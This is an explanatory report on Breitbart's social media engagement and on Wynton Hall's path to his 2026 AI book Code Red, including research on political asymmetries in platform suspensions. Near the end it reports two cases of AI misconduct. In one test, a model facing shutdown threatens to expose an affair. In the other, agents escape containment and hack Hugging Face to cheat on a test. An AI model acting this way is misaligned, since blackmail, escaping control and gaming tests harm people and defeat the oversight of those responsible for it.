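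Breitbart often sought reactions on Facebook rather than visits to its site. Its three most popular Facebook posts of November 2019 were all open questions to readers, according to VICE News' *How Breitbart Is Crushing Mainstream Media on Facebook*. One asked whether Representative Adam Schiff, who was leading the impeachment inquiry into Trump, should resign. Such questions invite comments, and Facebook told VICE News that it gave comments particular weight when deciding which posts to show to more people. Marlow said he would rather have readers come to the site, but that the posts helped in "developing the brand."

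A count of interactions is a cruder measure of audience reaction than the PulseLine dials Hall had studied as a scholar, because it counts angry and friendly comments alike.

### Did Breitbart earn "billions of interactions"?

Breitbart says that Hall's "data-driven" strategies have earned "billions of interactions," meaning likes, comments, shares and similar responses. The total is plausible for the site, based on independent figures.

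The analytics company NewsWhip counted responses to political articles on Facebook and Twitter from May 13 to June 13, 2016, in *Who are the Biggest Politics Publishers on Social?* (2016). Breitbart came first with 9.1 million responses, ahead of the *Huffington Post* with 7.3 million and *The Hill* with 5.5 million. About 89 percent of Breitbart's total came from Facebook. At that pace, Breitbart would take a little over nine years to reach a billion responses.

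Three years later the pace was faster. Using data from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking Facebook posts, VICE News counted 57.8 million interactions with Breitbart's page in roughly the three months from September 1, 2019. The *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* together had 42.6 million. Breitbart's page had only 4 million followers, about an eighth of CNN's. At that rate, it would have passed a billion interactions in just over four years and two billion in under nine. The impeachment fight probably made those months unusually busy, but the figure covers only Facebook.

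NPR's *Outrage as a Business Model* (2021) found that Breitbart had generally drawn more Facebook engagement than traditional news organizations over the previous year. In the first quarter of 2025, Breitbart was among the top ten of the 50 publishers in NewsWhip's *Social Publishing Index* (2025) for engagement on X, formerly Twitter.

But interactions are a poor measure of how many people Breitbart reaches, because a few devoted followers who comment on everything can produce more interactions than a much larger audience that only reads. NPR noted that, by Facebook's own figures from October 2020, fewer people saw the conservative posts with the most engagement than saw articles from mainstream outlets. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) does not list Breitbart among the 20 websites or the 20 pages with the most US viewers in either of the first two quarters of 2026. Fox News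 made the list of pages in both quarters, and Newsmax, a smaller conservative outlet, made it in the second with 86.6 million viewers. Breitbart could still have had tens of millions of viewers, since the last page on that quarter's list had 81.6 million.

Engagement also didn't reliably bring people to the site. The measurement company comScore estimated that Breitbart's monthly visitors fell from nearly 23 million in November 2016 to 5.2 million in October 2019, just as its Facebook page was outperforming those of much larger newspapers. Marlow disputed this and said the site had about 20 million readers a month. VICE News pointed out that US regulators had charged comScore in 2019 with inflating its own business figures, though that doesn't show its estimate for Breitbart was wrong.

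These measurements don't show how much Hall himself contributed. He was responsible for Breitbart's social media for at least part of the period, so he deserves some of the credit for its engagement. But Marlow's newsroom supplied the stories, Trump supplied much of the subject matter, and Facebook's ranking system favored posts that provoked comments. Breitbart has published nothing that would separate Hall's contribution from theirs, such as results from before and after he took over.

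## How did Hall come to write about artificial intelligence?

Hall began researching AI around 2023, spoke about it at a conservative conference in September 2025 and published *Code Red* in March 2026. He says he took up the subject because AI was becoming powerful and the left was willing to use technology to silence conservatives. Twitter did suspend Trump supporters far more often than Biden supporters after the 2020 election, but researchers have found a possible explanation other than political bias.

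### His own account

In November 2026 Hall said that his job running Breitbart's social media had led him to write about AI. He said he had watched AI grow more powerful while the left showed it was ready to use technology against conservatives, so he left the "shadows" of ghostwriting to warn people under his own name.

He gave this explanation eight months after the book came out, while he was still promoting it, and it may make the decision sound simpler than it was. But the part about his job is plausible, because a social media director depends every day on software that decides who sees a post and would notice early when that software changed.

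Hall said in one account that his research took two years and in another that it took more than two and a half. Counted back from publication, the first figure puts the start in March 2024 and the second puts it before mid-September 2023. Authors usually hand in a manuscript months before it goes on sale, so he probably started earlier than either count suggests, and 2023 is the best estimate.

By then the biggest fights over suspended accounts were about two years old, but ChatGPT was new, released by OpenAI in November 2022. So Hall's complaint about silencing probably came first, and AI gave him a reason to write a book about it.

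### Did platforms silence conservatives?

Hall made the accusation at more length in a June 2026 podcast interview with Rice, *What Do We Win If We Beat China in the AI Race?* (Rice, 2026). He said technology companies had "shackled and muzzled" conservatives during Joe Biden's presidency. He said they used AI to "scan and ban" supposed hate speech and misinformation, and worked with the Global Disinformation Index, an organization that rates news sites for advertisers.

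This combines the claim that platforms punished conservatives more with a claim about why. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues examined both in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024).

The researchers drew a random sample of 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. The researchers recorded which news sites each person had linked to before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reported that Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

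So Hall is right about the outcome, at least for these users. But the typical Trump supporter in the sample had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the typical Biden supporter. If Twitter suspended people for spreading misinformation, regardless of their politics, it would still have suspended more Trump supporters.

An obvious objection is that someone has to decide which sites are low-quality, and fact-checkers may lean left. The researchers therefore also used ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, and then ratings from the Republicans alone. The gap remained each time. The libertarian magazine Reason, which has no obvious motive to defend content moderation, considered this the study's main advantage over earlier work in Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social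 Media Suspensions?*

The researchers didn't know why Twitter suspended any particular account, and they said their results don't rule out bias. The sample covers politically active users around one unusual election, when Trump supporters had a special reason to share false claims about a stolen vote. The study also can't show whether officials pressed companies to remove lawful speech, which is a separate question from whether the companies applied their own rules evenly.

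Later evidence from X, formerly Twitter, supports the same conclusion. X lets users propose a correction, called a Community Note, for a misleading post. The note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analyzed 218,382 proposed notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts that drew a proposed note, and 70 percent of those whose note was rated helpful. The imbalance grew when agreement was required, whereas it should have narrowed if it came from Democrats flagging their opponents. Democrats also posted more on X over the period, so the imbalance wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

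Platforms also police things other than misinformation, though. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A platform that enforced only a civility rule might therefore have penalized liberals more, so the side that a neutral policy penalizes more seems to depend on what the policy forbids.

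Hall's own workplace is an awkward example for him. In late 2019 Breitbart's Facebook page drew more interactions than the pages of four major newspapers combined. It might have done even better under different rules, but it was still highly visible.

### The 2025 conference talk

Hall presented his argument in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of nationalist conservatives. His main line was that "code is upstream from culture." Andrew Breitbart used to say that politics is downstream from culture, meaning that films, news and entertainment shape people's views before any politician reaches them. Hall added that if people learn about the world through AI systems, whoever builds those systems influences culture, and through it politics.

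Hall then discussed AI's effect on jobs. A chatbot mostly helps an employee with a task, such as drafting a letter, and someone still has to decide what to do next. Agentic AI can carry out a series of steps with little direction, which Hall described as real job replacement. He expected a political fight over whether job losses would justify a universal basic income (UBI), regular cash payments to everyone with no work requirement.

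Supporters of UBI argue that people will need an income if machines do most paid work. Hall objects that the payments would make citizens dependent on the government, and in its description of *Code Red*, his publisher accuses "elites" of planning to use job losses for that purpose. As an alternative, he suggested to Rice that children be taught to start businesses instead of applying for jobs. That is sensible advice for some families, but it doesn't answer the case for UBI if job losses are very large. A new business needs capital and customers, and both would be scarce in the kind of collapse he warns about.

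The size of AI's effects on jobs is uncertain, and Hall was more careful about this with Rice than his publisher was in the book's description. The description cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Hall said office workers were more exposed than tradespeople, some of whom were earning 30 percent more because of the boom in data centers. He said "we'll have to wait and see" whether programmers would lose their jobs or just get more done.

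His other fear at the conference was automated bureaucracy, in which software replaces officials in making government decisions. This concern applies whether or not the software leans left. Someone refused a permit or a benefit can argue with an official or find out who made the decision, but may have no such recourse against an automated system.

### What is in *Code Red*?

Hall uses the title *Code Red* in two senses. A code red is an emergency alarm, and Hall thinks conservatives are ignoring one. The other sense is a code for "red", or Republican, America, meaning a set of conservative principles for dealing with AI.

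The central charge is that technology companies are, in the publisher's words, "quietly hard-coding left-wing ideology" into the systems people use every day. "Hard-coding" is a poor description of how chatbots work, because developers do not write their opinions in line by line. A chatbot's leanings come from the text it is trained on and from further training in which people or other AI systems rate its answers. Companies can push this process in a political direction, but a slant can also appear unintentionally. As with the Twitter suspensions, an unequal result is a good reason to investigate but does not prove a motive.

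The description also says that 99 percent of Americans use AI, most of them without realizing it. Hall told Rice that this includes AI built into weather apps and navigation. The figure is believable under such a broad definition, but it is little help in estimating how many people get political information from a chatbot.

Hall wants the United States to lead in AI without adopting the Chinese government's methods of control. His slogan is that America should win "without becoming China." This position fits with his objection to "scan and ban."

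Hall likes the idea of cheap AI tutors for families who can't afford a human one, but he worries that children will plagiarize, stop thinking for themselves and absorb the politics of whoever built the system. He tells parents to make sure their children can use AI, because employers will expect it, but not to let them lean on it "like a crutch."

He is much more hostile to AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Hall argues that a partner that always agrees and has no needs of its own gives users unrealistic expectations of other people, isolates them and encourages what he calls "self worship." He told Rice about a married man who said he loved his AI girlfriend more than his wife. Hall said such cases were "becoming pervasive."

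A few striking stories can't establish that, and the millions of subscribers he mentioned may include many casual users. Hall also blamed pandemic school closures for isolating teenagers before AI companions became popular. If he is right, loneliness may be as much a cause of companion use as a result of it.

The last theme is faith, where Hall expects AI to change "how and what we worship," in the publisher's words, but suggests that its most surprising result could be a spiritual revival. He is religious himself, and rejected the idea that people live in a computer simulation, telling Rice that they are "God's creation."

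### How far does he support building AI?

Hall wants the United States to build AI and stay ahead of China. He calls AI's benefits "roses" and its dangers "landmines," and the benefits he lists include better tutoring and military intelligence. In an interview with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, summarized in Newt's World's *The Race to Control AI*, he discussed the need for more government spending on AI. He also called AI both a tool and a form of political power, which helps explain why he thinks the country can't leave it to others.

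His economic argument rests partly on the day in January 2025 when Nvidia, the American chipmaker, lost about $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The shares later recovered, so the drop is better evidence of investors' nervousness than of lasting harm.

The security argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own code and each version helps build a better one. Hall told Rice that whoever achieves this first will pull so far ahead that "no one can catch up." Yet he had just said that the race has no finish line, and an unbeatable lead would be very close to one. DeepSeek also shows that a rival can catch up quickly. Self-improvement could be too fast for rivals to match, but the only reason Hall gave for thinking so was the idea of exponential growth.

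The dangers he stresses are mostly about control. He accepts military AI, which he said can sift aerial footage and other intelligence to find targets, but he wants people "not just in the loop, but in command," because a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. He warned that terrorists could get expert help from AI with chemical and biological weapons or fit cheap drones with facial recognition. He also said Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was exposing security flaws that people had missed for 27 years.

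In some of his examples, AI systems act against their developers' wishes. Hall described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be shut down, found evidence of an affair in its supposed boss's email and threatened to reveal it. He said that this was a test and that nothing of the kind had happened "in the wild."

In July 2026 Hall had a real incident to talk about, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported for Fortune that two models had escaped a controlled environment with no internet access and hacked the company to cheat on an internal test.

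The break-in is good evidence for Hall's view that developers need better containment. It fits less well with his emphasis on China and terrorists, since the agents belonged to a leading American company and no enemy had directed them. Containment takes time and money, and a country that believes it could never catch up after falling behind will be tempted to skimp on it. Hall wants both speed and safeguards, but he did not tell Rice which should take priority when they conflict.

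Hall does not trust the companies building AI. He thinks technology executives became friendly to Trump because data centers need federal approvals, and that they could change sides again under another president. He told Rice that Anthropic and its circle of investors had given $200 million to Democrats and almost nothing to Republicans. He did not say where the figure came from.

### Launch and reception

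*Code Red* came out on March 17, 2026, from Broadside Books, the conservative imprint of HarperCollins, which had also published *Clinton Cash*. *Code Red* made the *New York Times* bestseller list.

Schweizer called the book "one of the most important books in years," but he leads the institute where Hall is a fellow and has worked with him for almost two decades. Breitbart's chiefs, who also praised it, are Hall's colleagues. The endorsements from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and the journalist Michael Shellenberger carry more weight because neither works with him, though publishers print only favorable endorsements.

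Hall followed the launch with speeches, book signings and interviews, many of them with sympathetic hosts. One host, A.J. Rice, is an old friend who told listeners that his public relations firm had helped promote the book. Rice mostly agreed with Hall and never pressed him for evidence that technology companies had targeted conservatives for their views, so the interview explains Hall's views well but does little to test them.

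Hall does not seem to have managed to "anchor left" with his own book, *Code Red*. As of early December 2026, no outlet outside conservative media appears to have reviewed it, so there is no published criticism from those outlets.
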